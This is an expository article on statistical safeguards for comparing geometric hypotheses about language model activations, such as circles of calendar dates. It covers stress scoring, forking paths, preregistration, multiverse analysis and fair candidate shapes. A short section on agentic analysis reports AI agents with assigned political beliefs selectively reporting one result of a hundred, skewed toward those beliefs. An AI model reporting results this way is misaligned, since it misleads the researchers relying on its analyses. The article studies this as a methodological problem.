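# Statistical safeguards for choosing among geometric hypotheses about neural network activations

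## Geometric hypotheses about activations and how they are scored

A geometric hypothesis about a neural network is a claim about how its internal states are arranged, for instance that the states for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, have made many such claims about language models. They often fit several candidate shapes to the internal states, score the fits and report the best one. But a shape can score best by chance, because the other candidates were poor, or because somebody kept trying layers until one produced a nice picture. Statistical safeguards are procedures for ruling out these explanations, or at least quantifying them.

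### Calendar dates inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, for arithmetic. This model has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of thirty tokens therefore yields 960 activations, and anyone who wants to study them has to pick a layer and a token position first.

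In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025; published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026) studied how language models represent calendar dates, among other things. In their example, a prompt gives three birthdays, Alice's on 16 May, Bob's on 10 March and Charles's on 29 June, and ends with "The oldest is". The right answer is Bob, so the prompt's label is his birthday. Labels run from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December, which makes 10 March 68/364, or about 0.19. The researchers generated 1,992 date prompts, kept those the model answered correctly, and read activations at three positions: the last token of the date, the last token of the prompt, and the answer. Activations for late December should sit next to those for early January if dates lie on a circle, and furthest from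 them if dates lie on a line.

Circles drew attention to the subject. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found weekdays and months in circular order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century in a similar arrangement in GPT-2. For whole numbers, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that historical years form a rippled curve. The same curve, and the circle of months, also appeared in simple word embeddings that learn only from how often words occur near each other. Categories tend to form clusters, and *Bilinear autoencoders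 find interpretable manifolds* (2026) lists clusters and cones among the shapes in Qwen 3.5. Some quantities may have no tidy shape. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) found a one-dimensional curve for the nesting depth of brackets but nothing coherent for the order of magnitude of a number.

These reports do not always agree. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that, before the helix, other groups had modelled numbers as a circle in base 10 and as a line. The shape can also change with the question. When Tiblias and colleagues kept the birthdays but asked who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle. So a common scale for comparing the shapes would be useful.

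### Supervised multidimensional scaling, step by step

In supervised multidimensional scaling, the user picks a candidate shape. The method then looks for a lower-dimensional projection of the activations in which that shape appears, and scores how well the projection matches it.

A candidate shape enters as a distance function on labels, a rule for how far apart two prompts ought to be given only their labels. Write δ for the absolute difference between two labels, λ for the absolute difference between their logarithms, and M for the largest label. The study used seven functions:

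| Candidate shape | Ideal distance | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | δ | a straight line |
| Log-linear | λ | a line on which large values crowd together |
| Semicircular | 2 sin(πδ/2) | half a circle, with its ends far apart |
| Log-semicircular | 2 sin(πλ/2) | half a circle with the same crowding |
| Circular | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | a full circle of radius 1, measured straight across |
| Discrete circular | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | a ring of whole steps, measured along the rim |
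| Cluster | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | every value equally far from every other |

The discrete circle works only for integer labels. With weekdays numbered 0 to 6, M is 6, and the distance from day 6 to day 0 is min(6, 1) = 1, as it should be. For labels between 0 and 1, the same formula would never wrap around.

Take three prompts whose right answers have birthdays on 15 January, 2 July and 18 December. Their labels are 0.038, 0.500 and 0.964.

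| Pair of dates | Label difference δ | Distance on the line | Distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January and 2 July | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.99 |
| 2 July and 18 December | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.99 |
| 15 January and 18 December | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

For the last pair on the circle, the shorter way round is 1 − 0.926 = 0.074 of a year, so the distance is 2 sin(π × 0.074) = 0.46. These distances matter only in proportion to each other. The distance between January and December is twice the distance from either to July on the line, but less than a quarter of it on the circle.

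Next, classical scaling turns the table of ideal distances into ideal coordinates. With n prompts, put the squared distances into a matrix D and compute

$$H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HDH, \qquad B = V\Lambda V^\top, \qquad Y = V_m\Lambda_m^{1/2}.$$

Multiplying by H on both sides moves the origin to the centroid of the points and, with the factor of −½, converts squared distances into inner products. The coordinates are the m leading eigenvectors in V, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue in Λ. Row i of Y is the position the hypothesis predicts for prompt i, computed without using any activations.

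Tiblias and colleagues set m to 3 because four equally distant clusters, such as the seasons, form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. But in three dimensions, no more than four points can be equally far from one another, so 365 separate dates cannot form the cluster shape. This puts the cluster hypothesis at a disadvantage on the date task, regardless of the language model.

Now the activations come in. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, finds a linear map W from activations to ideal coordinates:

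$$W = Y^\top X_c\,(X_c^\top X_c + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1,$$

where X_c holds the activations minus their mean. The regression stands in for a harder problem, matching the squared distances directly, which is expensive to solve. The penalty matters because the study capped the number of activations at 500 per model and task, while each activation has thousands of entries. With more adjustable weights than data points, a linear map without a penalty can generally hit any 500 targets exactly, whatever the shape. A good fit on the prompts that produced W is therefore close to worthless as evidence.

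For this reason the score comes from other prompts. Stress compares distances in the projection with ideal distances, over pairs of unseen activations:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W\hat{x}_i - W\hat{x}_j\rVert - \hat{d}_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^{\,2}}.$$

The hats mark unseen data. A score of zero would be a perfect match, and the denominator keeps shapes from scoring worse just because their ideal distances are longer.

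Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three dates above are unseen and that the circle's map places them 1.80, 1.75 and 0.70 apart, in the order of the table. The errors are 0.19, 0.24 and 0.24, and S is 0.15/8.13, or about 0.02. The line has its own map, which might give 0.30, 0.35 and 0.65. Its errors are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.28, and S is 0.12/1.29, or about 0.09. The circle scores better because its S is lower. Papers often report −log S, for which higher is better. With natural logarithms, that is roughly 4.0 for the circle and 2.4 for the line.

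### Why some shape always comes first

One of the seven shapes will score highest even if none of them is present in the activations. The discovery routine in the method's software, UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, sorts the shapes by score and prints the top one as the "best matching shape". It does this even for the sample data in the package's instructions, which are random numbers with random labels. According to the same instructions, a mean cross-validation score cannot show that one shape is statistically better than another.

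A starker case in the study is a variant of the date task that asks about warm and cold months. It has only two labels, and two points fit any shape equally well. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, six of the seven shapes have the same score, 6.306. The circle scores 0.000, presumably because labels 0 and 1 are the same point on a circle, which leaves no distances to fit. Tiblias and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend simpler methods for two-valued concepts, but their table of winners still lists a log-semicircle alongside the clusters for this task.

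With 365 possible dates the shapes do separate, but not by much. For the same model, averaged over 500 resamplings of the prompts, the values of −log S were:

| Candidate shape | −log S on the date task |
|---|---|
| Circular | 2.268 |
| Discrete circular | 2.211 |
| Semicircular | 2.146 |
| Log-semicircular | 1.956 |
| Linear | 1.854 |
| Log-linear | 1.225 |
| Cluster | 0.462 |

If the logarithm is natural, the circle's stress is 0.104 and the discrete circle's is 0.110. Tiblias and colleagues say that different shapes often have similar scores, and they added significance tests to separate them. One explanation they offer for the close scores is that models build several valid representations of the same concept at once.

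The line may also score well because each shape gets its own linear map W, fitted to make the activations match that shape as closely as possible. Karkada and colleagues derive that the coordinates of the months should be sine and cosine waves over the year, a slow pair plus faster and weaker ones. A linear map can add these waves to approximate a straight ramp from January to December, with the errors concentrated around New Year. The slowest wave alone accounts for 61% of the variance of such a ramp, and the first three together account for 83%. Activations that contain a clear circle can therefore still give the line a fairly high score.

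### Some statistical vocabulary

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test tries to reject. For the dates, it might be that the circle and the line describe the activations equally well, so each is equally likely to score better on a given model. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The circle beat the line on the date task in all seven models with resampled scores. Under the null hypothesis, this has probability 1/128, or 0.008. If the line winning on all seven models would count as equally extreme, the p-value is 0.016. This calculation assumes that the seven results are independent, but three of the models are base versions of three of the others, so the evidence is weaker than 0.016 suggests.

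Overfitting means fitting accidental patterns in a dataset that do not recur in new data. Bassi and Tomar found a severe case when they trained linear classifiers to read bracket depth from activations. The classifiers were at least 99% accurate on the training examples but only 53 to 57% accurate on new ones. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the classifiers had learned which bracket characters tended to go with which depth.

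The remaining terms apply to sets of tests. A single test at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests, and it rises quickly with the number of tests. For 20 independent tests at that threshold where every null hypothesis is true, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The false discovery rate, a less strict standard, is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. A group that holds it at 5% and reports 200 discoveries should expect up to about ten of them to be wrong. The choice between the two standards matters for the study by Tiblias and colleagues, which fitted over sixty thousand shapes.

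### What to ask of a winning shape

Held-out stress measures how well a hypothesis fits new prompts about the same dates, though a low score still depends on how much those prompts differ from the ones used for fitting. It does not test the fit to new labels. The 365 dates give points nearly all the way round the circle, but there are only seven weekdays, so the curve between them is interpolated. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for activations between the weekdays and found the gaps essentially empty. They concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

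A low stress does not establish that a hypothesized shape fits better than its rivals, since the runner-up may have nearly the same stress. The comparison also depends on which rivals are included. Beating a cluster shape that cannot fit into three dimensions is only weak evidence for a circle.

The top-ranked shape can depend on the resampling method. When Tiblias and colleagues scored shapes for the date task in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B by repeated cross-validation, the discrete circle came first. When they resampled the prompts 500 times instead, the ordinary circle came first, by 1.862 to 1.841. This difference hardly matters for deciding whether dates wrap around, but it matters for deciding whether the circle is discrete or ordinary.

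The stress formula does not include the model's output, so only an experiment that alters the activations can show whether the model uses a geometric structure. Engels and colleagues ran such experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both models use their circles to add days to weekdays and months to months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. That model also has a circle of months, but to find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, then converts 14 to February.

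## Fixing the analysis before seeing the scores

On the date task, switching from cross-validation to resampling alone changed the top-ranked shape. This choice is one of about ten that go into a shape's score, and researchers often make some of them after seeing results. Doing so raises the chance of a false finding, even if they run only one test.

### One test where there could have been many

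Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (*False-Positive Psychology*, 2011) called these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated experiments with no real effect and tested them at the 0.05 threshold. When the simulated researcher could choose between two correlated outcomes or their average, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add ten observations per group after a nonsignificant first test, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions, it rose to 60.7%. They then used the same freedom in an experiment with real students and got a significant result (p = 0.040) that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people nearly a year and a half younger.

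These simulated researchers ran every analysis and kept one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that an honest researcher who runs one analysis can have the same problem. They distinguished four procedures, where T is the test statistic, y the data and φ the full set of analytic choices:

| Procedure | Notation | Example with shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A single classical test | T(y) | There is only one layer and one way to test it |
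| A test chosen in advance | T(y; φ) | The plan names layer 16 before anyone sees the activations |
| One test, chosen in light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) | The researcher plots all layers and tests the one with the clearest ring |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The researcher tests all layers and reports the best |

They argue that researchers often let the data guide them to one test. When criticized for multiple comparisons, these researchers truthfully reply that they didn't search through many tests for a significant result. But a p-value is a probability over datasets that might have occurred, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those other datasets.

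Suppose none of ten layers contains a ring, and the ten possible tests are independent. Testing a layer chosen beforehand has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the researcher instead looks at plots of all ten layers and tests only the most promising one, the chance can be much higher. When the plots reliably show which layer would score best, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, the same as if the researcher had run all ten tests. Correcting for the number of tests would not help, because the researcher ran only one. In practice, plots are a less reliable guide and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true rate is between 5% and 40%. Nobody can calculate it without knowing which layer the researcher would have picked if the plots had looked different.

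Researchers may make these choices without noticing them. Gelman and Loken compared two papers on women's fertility from the same journal and year. One defined high fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both teams could cite precedent for their definitions, and both reported statistically significant results.

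### Counting the paths in a shape comparison

A comparison of shapes for calendar dates involves at least nine choices. The options below are a modest selection:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | "The oldest is", or a reworded question | 2 |
| Filtering | all prompts, or only those the model answers correctly | 2 |
| Token position | end of the date, end of the prompt, or the answer | 3 |
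| Layer | 8, 16, 24 or 32 | 4 |
| Preprocessing | subtract the mean, or also scale activations to equal length | 2 |
| Dimension of the projection | 3 or 10 | 2 |
| Regularisation | a fixed penalty of 0.1, or one tuned by cross-validation | 2 |
| Candidate list | the seven shapes, or those seven and a helix | 2 |
| Score | stress, or the rank correlation between distances | 2 |

The product is 1,536 complete analyses, or specifications, and 12,288 with all 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Many would presumably give the same winner, but some choices clearly favour particular shapes. In three dimensions, for example, the cluster shape cannot fit 365 dates.

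Researchers can give decent reasons for nearly every option in the table, so a well-argued methods section is weak protection against choosing an option after seeing its results. For example, a researcher who sees a circle in three dimensions and no clear shape in ten can justify using three dimensions, but could have defended ten as easily.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a network with 32,491 connections. An example of this behaviour is completing "Tom and Anna went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Mahale was concerned with the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.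 A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst using the same tool would submit an incompatible one.

Mahale committed a plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The grid had seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective for finding the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation, the method of disabling a connection | 7 |
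| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for five of the ablation methods |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed for sampling prompts | 5 |

Two ablation methods never use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The whole grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold rule. A fixed program translated each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a claim about its location and size, such as "early layers, distributed".

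The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications produce different claims. If n_c of the N specifications produce claim c, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The plan had set a threshold of 20%, and the maximum with nine possible claims is about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, but even the plan's most lenient standard required 80% agreement on one claim. The second most common claim, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5% and contradicts the first.

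Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.1%. This is a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour is located, and it is still above the 20% threshold.

Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. Over the whole grid, random circuits looked more stable than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network, so it always produces the same claim. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for random ones, so discovery does find something. But this advantage comes from the smaller circuits. Circuits with only ten connections make up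 over half of the equal-size pairs, and between 500 and 2,000 connections the random circuits agreed more often than the discovered ones.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports similar instability. It measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Resampling the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some changes of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.07 to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

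Different circuits could still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits differed by word frequency, but connections specific to one frequency band also worked in the others. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Mahale tested for this by checking whether the GPT-2 circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Agreement beyond chance was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so those circuits are not interchangeable. But some got only about half the prompts right, and circuits that barely perform the task are weak evidence that the task has several mechanisms.

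Mahale studied one model and one task. Mahale had committed to a plan for a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The percentages do not carry over to shape comparisons, because circuit discovery selects from thousands of connections, while a shape comparison selects from a short list with several nearly equivalent entries. Researchers can still apply the method to shape comparisons, which also derive a claim from a set of choices, by counting how often the claim changes when the choices do.

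### A dated plan with decision rules

The simplest remedy is preregistration: writing down the analysis, with a date that others can check, before seeing the data it will be used on. For the date task, a plan might specify Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, layer 16, the last token of the prompt, correctly answered prompts only, the seven shapes, three dimensions and a penalty of 0.1. It also needs rules for turning numbers into conclusions. Suppose the researcher cares about differences of at least 0.2 in −log S, which is a stress about 18% lower:

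| 95% interval for the circle's lead over a rival | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| entirely above 0.2 | the circle fits better |
| entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 | no difference that matters |
| entirely below −0.2 | the rival fits better |
| anything else | undecided |

In the resampled scores for this model, the circle led the line by 0.41 and the discrete circle by 0.06. If the intervals for these leads were 0.30 to 0.53 and 0.02 to 0.09 (invented numbers), the circle would beat the line but not the discrete circle. Under an ordinary significance test it would beat both, because both intervals exclude zero.

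*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) used rules of this kind in a geometric study of Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is, loosely, how much activation space twists within a small region of a plane. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Richards predicted that planes spanned by two active features would have more holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The plan required an increase of at least 25% and allowed four verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive, and undefined if the planes could not be matched in size. Richards froze this plan before inspecting 2,340 measurements at 390 activations.

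Planes with two active features had about 25% less holonomy (interval 14% to 36%). Under the rules, this falsified the prediction, and Richards could not rescue it by switching to another layer or another kind of plane. However, the rules did not cover an effect in the opposite direction. The counterpart of a 25% increase on a ratio scale is a 20% decrease, which lies inside the interval. There is therefore good evidence of a reversal, but not that it is large enough to matter by the study's own standard.

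Plans may change if the record shows what changed and when. Before touching the experimental sample, Richards noticed that the variance used to choose the sample size came from the wrong site in the network, and recorded one revision. Mahale logged each deviation with its date and whether the decision came before or after the affected result. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a set of tests on models of fluids, amended one plan seven minutes after committing it, when two short trial runs had been done but no evaluation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated explanations of network features, appended the outcomes to its plan and left the rules unedited.

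Everything outside the plan needs a label. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in language models, has four:

- **Preregistered:** the researchers froze thresholds and labels before the run.
- **Rule before running:** they thought of the analysis later, but wrote down how to read the result before seeing it.
- **Exploratory:** the code fixed a decision rule before the data, without a frozen plan.
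- **Pilot:** the run served to design a later plan and had no decision rule.

One preregistered gain in that study was 6.4 percentage points, below a threshold of 8.25, and the paper lists it as unclear. Without the threshold, it could easily have been counted as a success. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, has a separate category for predictions that the experiment turned out to be unable to score, and never counts them as passes or failures. Shape comparisons also need this category, for cases like the two-label task on which six shapes tied.

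Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as an easier remedy. One of their rules would require authors who drop observations to also report the results with them included. For the dates, this means publishing the scores for all prompts next to the scores for correctly answered ones. Disclosure takes almost no extra work, but it covers only the alternatives that the authors think to mention.

### Running every reasonable analysis

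If several options are equally defensible, a researcher can run them all and report how the conclusion varies, which is called a multiverse analysis. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with a panel underneath that shows which options produced each one. Mahale's curve plots claims instead of effect sizes, so it looks like a staircase whose widest step is the most common claim.

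Suppose the circle wins 900 of the 1,536 specifications for the date task, the discrete circle wins 400 and the semicircle wins 236. The most common winner has a 59% share, and the flip rate is 57%. But if the claim is only that dates lie on a closed loop, the circle and the discrete circle count as one answer, so the share rises to 85% and the flip rate falls to 26%. The same results can therefore look fragile or fairly robust depending on how precise the claim is, so the plan should fix the wording of the claim along with the grid. For this reason, Mahale fixed the program that wrote the claims.

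A p-value calculated from 1,300 wins out of 1,536 would be misleading, because the specifications are not independent observations. They all use the same model and largely the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to favour a loop, they will favour it in hundreds of specifications. The researcher also decides how many specifications there are. Using five penalty values instead of two would increase the grid to 3,840 specifications and shrink the p-value without adding any new prompts.

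Mahale calculated no p-values across specifications. The intervals came from resampling the specifications and describe uncertainty only within that grid. The specifications overlapped considerably, since the 7,561 claims came from only 3,218 distinct circuits. One of the four metrics accounted for a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the surviving circuits, because the threshold rule rarely eliminated its circuits. The 41.1% is therefore a share of this particular collection of analyses and should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

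No grid contains every reasonable path. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents independently analyze the same data. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from those analyses fell outside their fixed list of choices, and at least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

### Agents that try a hundred analyses

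AI agents make forking paths much easier to explore. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred. Some agents were told they were pro-immigration researchers and others that they were anti-immigration researchers, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously.

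The reported effects differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs, and the difference was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with such beliefs. A smaller difference remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relation between immigration and attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports on this and three other topics. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

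These reports looked fine because most of the individual analyses were fine. The selection was visible only in the log of the other 99. Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an m-value, which is roughly the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. By this measure, 13.5% of the results that human teams reported on the immigration question were among the most extreme 5%. An m-value depends on which agents and instructions generated the comparison set, and a low one suggests that an analysis is unusual but not necessarily wrong.

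Agents already generate and screen hypotheses about language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that looks for features specific to a topic or language. For Semitic languages, it found 3,394 candidates with statistical tests, and a language model then kept six. Across five language families, the share kept ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%. These features were significantly more active on text in their own languages than on other text, but the screening had selected them for that difference. A significance test of the six features means little unless the reader also knows about the 3,388 rejected candidates, which the paper does report.

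Discarded attempts also matter in a second part of the system, which rewrites its explanation of a feature up to four times. A rewritten explanation ranked above the original for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take as evidence that rewriting helps. But if the original and four rewrites were all equally good, one of the rewrites would come first 80% of the time. An agent that proposes shapes should likewise log every shape, layer and prompt set it tried, including those it dropped after one look at a plot.

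### Exploration, and what a plan cannot repair

A reasonable objection to planning the analysis in advance is that researchers find shapes by exploring. Someone who commits to lines and circles will not discover a helix. Gelman and Loken largely agree, and write of their own research that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". They also sympathize with researchers who say that a paper should report what they found, whatever they expected, as long as those researchers give up the usual argument from the p-value. Someone who finds a ring after plotting 32 layers can publish the ring and the plots, but should not attach p = 0.01 to it.

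Researchers can explore first and confirm afterwards. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment with a fixed protocol before publishing. Nosek and his colleagues estimated that the replication had over 99% power, meaning it would almost certainly succeed if the effect was as large as it first appeared, but the p-value was 0.59. New prompts are much easier to obtain than new volunteers, so interpretability researchers have little excuse for skipping replication.

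A plan works poorly when its author already knows the data. Gelman and Loken consider preregistration close to meaningless for election data that researchers have analysed many times. Similarly, a plan to look for the circle of months again in the same well-studied language model is not much of a test. The date on a plan also does not prove that nobody ran the analysis privately beforehand. *Readable Is Not Steerable* used code that blocked access to some of the test data until the plan was committed, which helps with sealed data but not with a public model that anyone can probe.

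Planning an analysis in advance also doesn't fix a flawed comparison. Richards fixed everything in advance, but the features in the planes with two active features were also the most strongly active pair, so these planes differed from the controls in more than meaning. The model may simply be smoother in directions it uses heavily. A later check found that distortion in the measuring procedure was associated with about 40% of the variation in the result. Richards therefore leaves the cause open. Similarly, if a cluster shape is confined to three dimensions, comparing it with a circle is biased against the cluster, even if the comparison is preregistered.

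## Choosing the candidate shapes and the null models

A comparison is fair only if every candidate shape has a realistic chance of winning and of losing. In the study by Tiblias and colleagues, some shapes were almost certain to win or almost certain to lose.

### Ties and impossible shapes

Ties like the one on the two-label task can also occur with more labels. Suppose the activations for the four seasons form four tight groups whose averages do not lie in one plane. A linear map can then send those averages to any four target points, whether they lie on a line, on a circle or at the corners of a tetrahedron.

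In the season task, for example, six of the seven shapes scored between 6.2 and 6.8 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (a stress of 0.001 to 0.002). The cluster shape ranked first, but with groups this tight, the differences mostly reflect scatter within each season, so they are weak evidence about how the model arranges the seasons relative to each other.

The discrete circle scored only 2.9 on this task because no set of points has straight-line distances that match its ideal ones, whatever the model. The ideal distances, measured along the rim, are 1 between neighbouring seasons and 2 between opposite ones. If spring and autumn are 2 apart and summer is 1 from both, summer must be exactly halfway between them. Winter must be there too, but it should be 2 away from summer. Classical scaling instead produces a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2. Its stress is 4 × 0.41² / (4 × 1² + 2 × 2²),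 or 0.057, and −log S is 2.86 with natural logarithms. The reported scores in seven models range from 2.83 to 3.05.

This handicap also affects the date task. In three dimensions, even the discrete circle's ideal coordinates have a stress of about 0.04, while an ordinary circle can reach 0. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ordinary circle had a stress of 0.104 and the discrete circle 0.110, so the handicap alone might explain the ordinary circle's lead.

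Keeping only three dimensions distorts clusters even more. Placing k points at equal distances takes k − 1 dimensions, so 365 dates need 364. If each date occurs once, all 364 eigenvalues are equal, so the method's choice of three is arbitrary. The resulting coordinates put the dates about 0.09 apart on average, instead of the ideal 1. Tiblias and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 10 and found that it mattered only for the cluster shape. They recommend using the same number for all shapes, for consistency, but even ten dimensions hold only eleven equidistant clusters. A fairer test of clustering would group the dates into twelve months and use eleven dimensions. The extra dimensions would not change the line or the circle, whose ideal coordinates there are zero.

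### Labels that build in the answer

The log-linear shape clearly scored best for durations and for how often events recur. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 2.94 on durations and 3.57 on recurring events, compared with 1.87 and 1.81 for the ordinary line. Tiblias and colleagues point out that their labels were logarithmically spaced, so the model's apparent compression of large quantities may come from the dataset.

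If the durations are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days, a model that stores them in order as five evenly spaced points fits the log-linear shape perfectly, because their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that computes logarithms fits it equally well. Durations of 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 days would separate the two explanations, because their ranks are still evenly spaced but the gap in base-2 logarithms is 2 between 1 and 4 days and about 0.3 between 13 and 16. The candidate list also needs a shape for plain rank order, which the original seven don't include.

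### Nested shapes and a smooth baseline

Some shapes contain others as special cases. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for numbers becomes a straight line when its circles have zero radius, so it can never do worse than the line on the data used for fitting. Scoring on held-out data removes some of this advantage, and the marginal likelihood (covered in a later section) penalises the extra flexibility directly.

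A list of named shapes should also include a generic smooth curve, such as a spline (a chain of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly). Position on this curve changes gradually with the label but follows no particular formula. For dates, two versions are worth fitting: an open curve, whose ends can be anywhere, and a closed curve, on which 31 December meets 1 January. The closed curve is a special case of the open one in which the ends meet.

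| Result on held-out data | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Open curve beats closed curve | dates change smoothly but do not wrap around |
| Closed curve matches open curve, and circle matches both | a roughly round loop |
| Closed curve matches open curve, and circle is worse | a loop of some other form |
| No curve beats unordered clusters | no evidence of smooth change |

Without this baseline, a circle may beat a line and a set of clusters only because it is the best smooth curve on the list.

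### Arcs and waves from smooth data

Smooth data can produce curves with no special cause. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. They then used multidimensional scaling to plot the members in three dimensions. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

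They explained the horseshoes with a simple model. Put n members at equal intervals along a political line from 0 to 1. If classical scaling receives the exact distances, it recovers the line. But suppose only short distances are reliable, so that the dissimilarity between two members a distance d apart is 1 − e^(−d), which levels off as d grows. The two leading coordinates are then approximately

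$$\sqrt{0.07}\,\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.02}\,\cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where x is the position on the line. Five members come out like this:

| Position on the line | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

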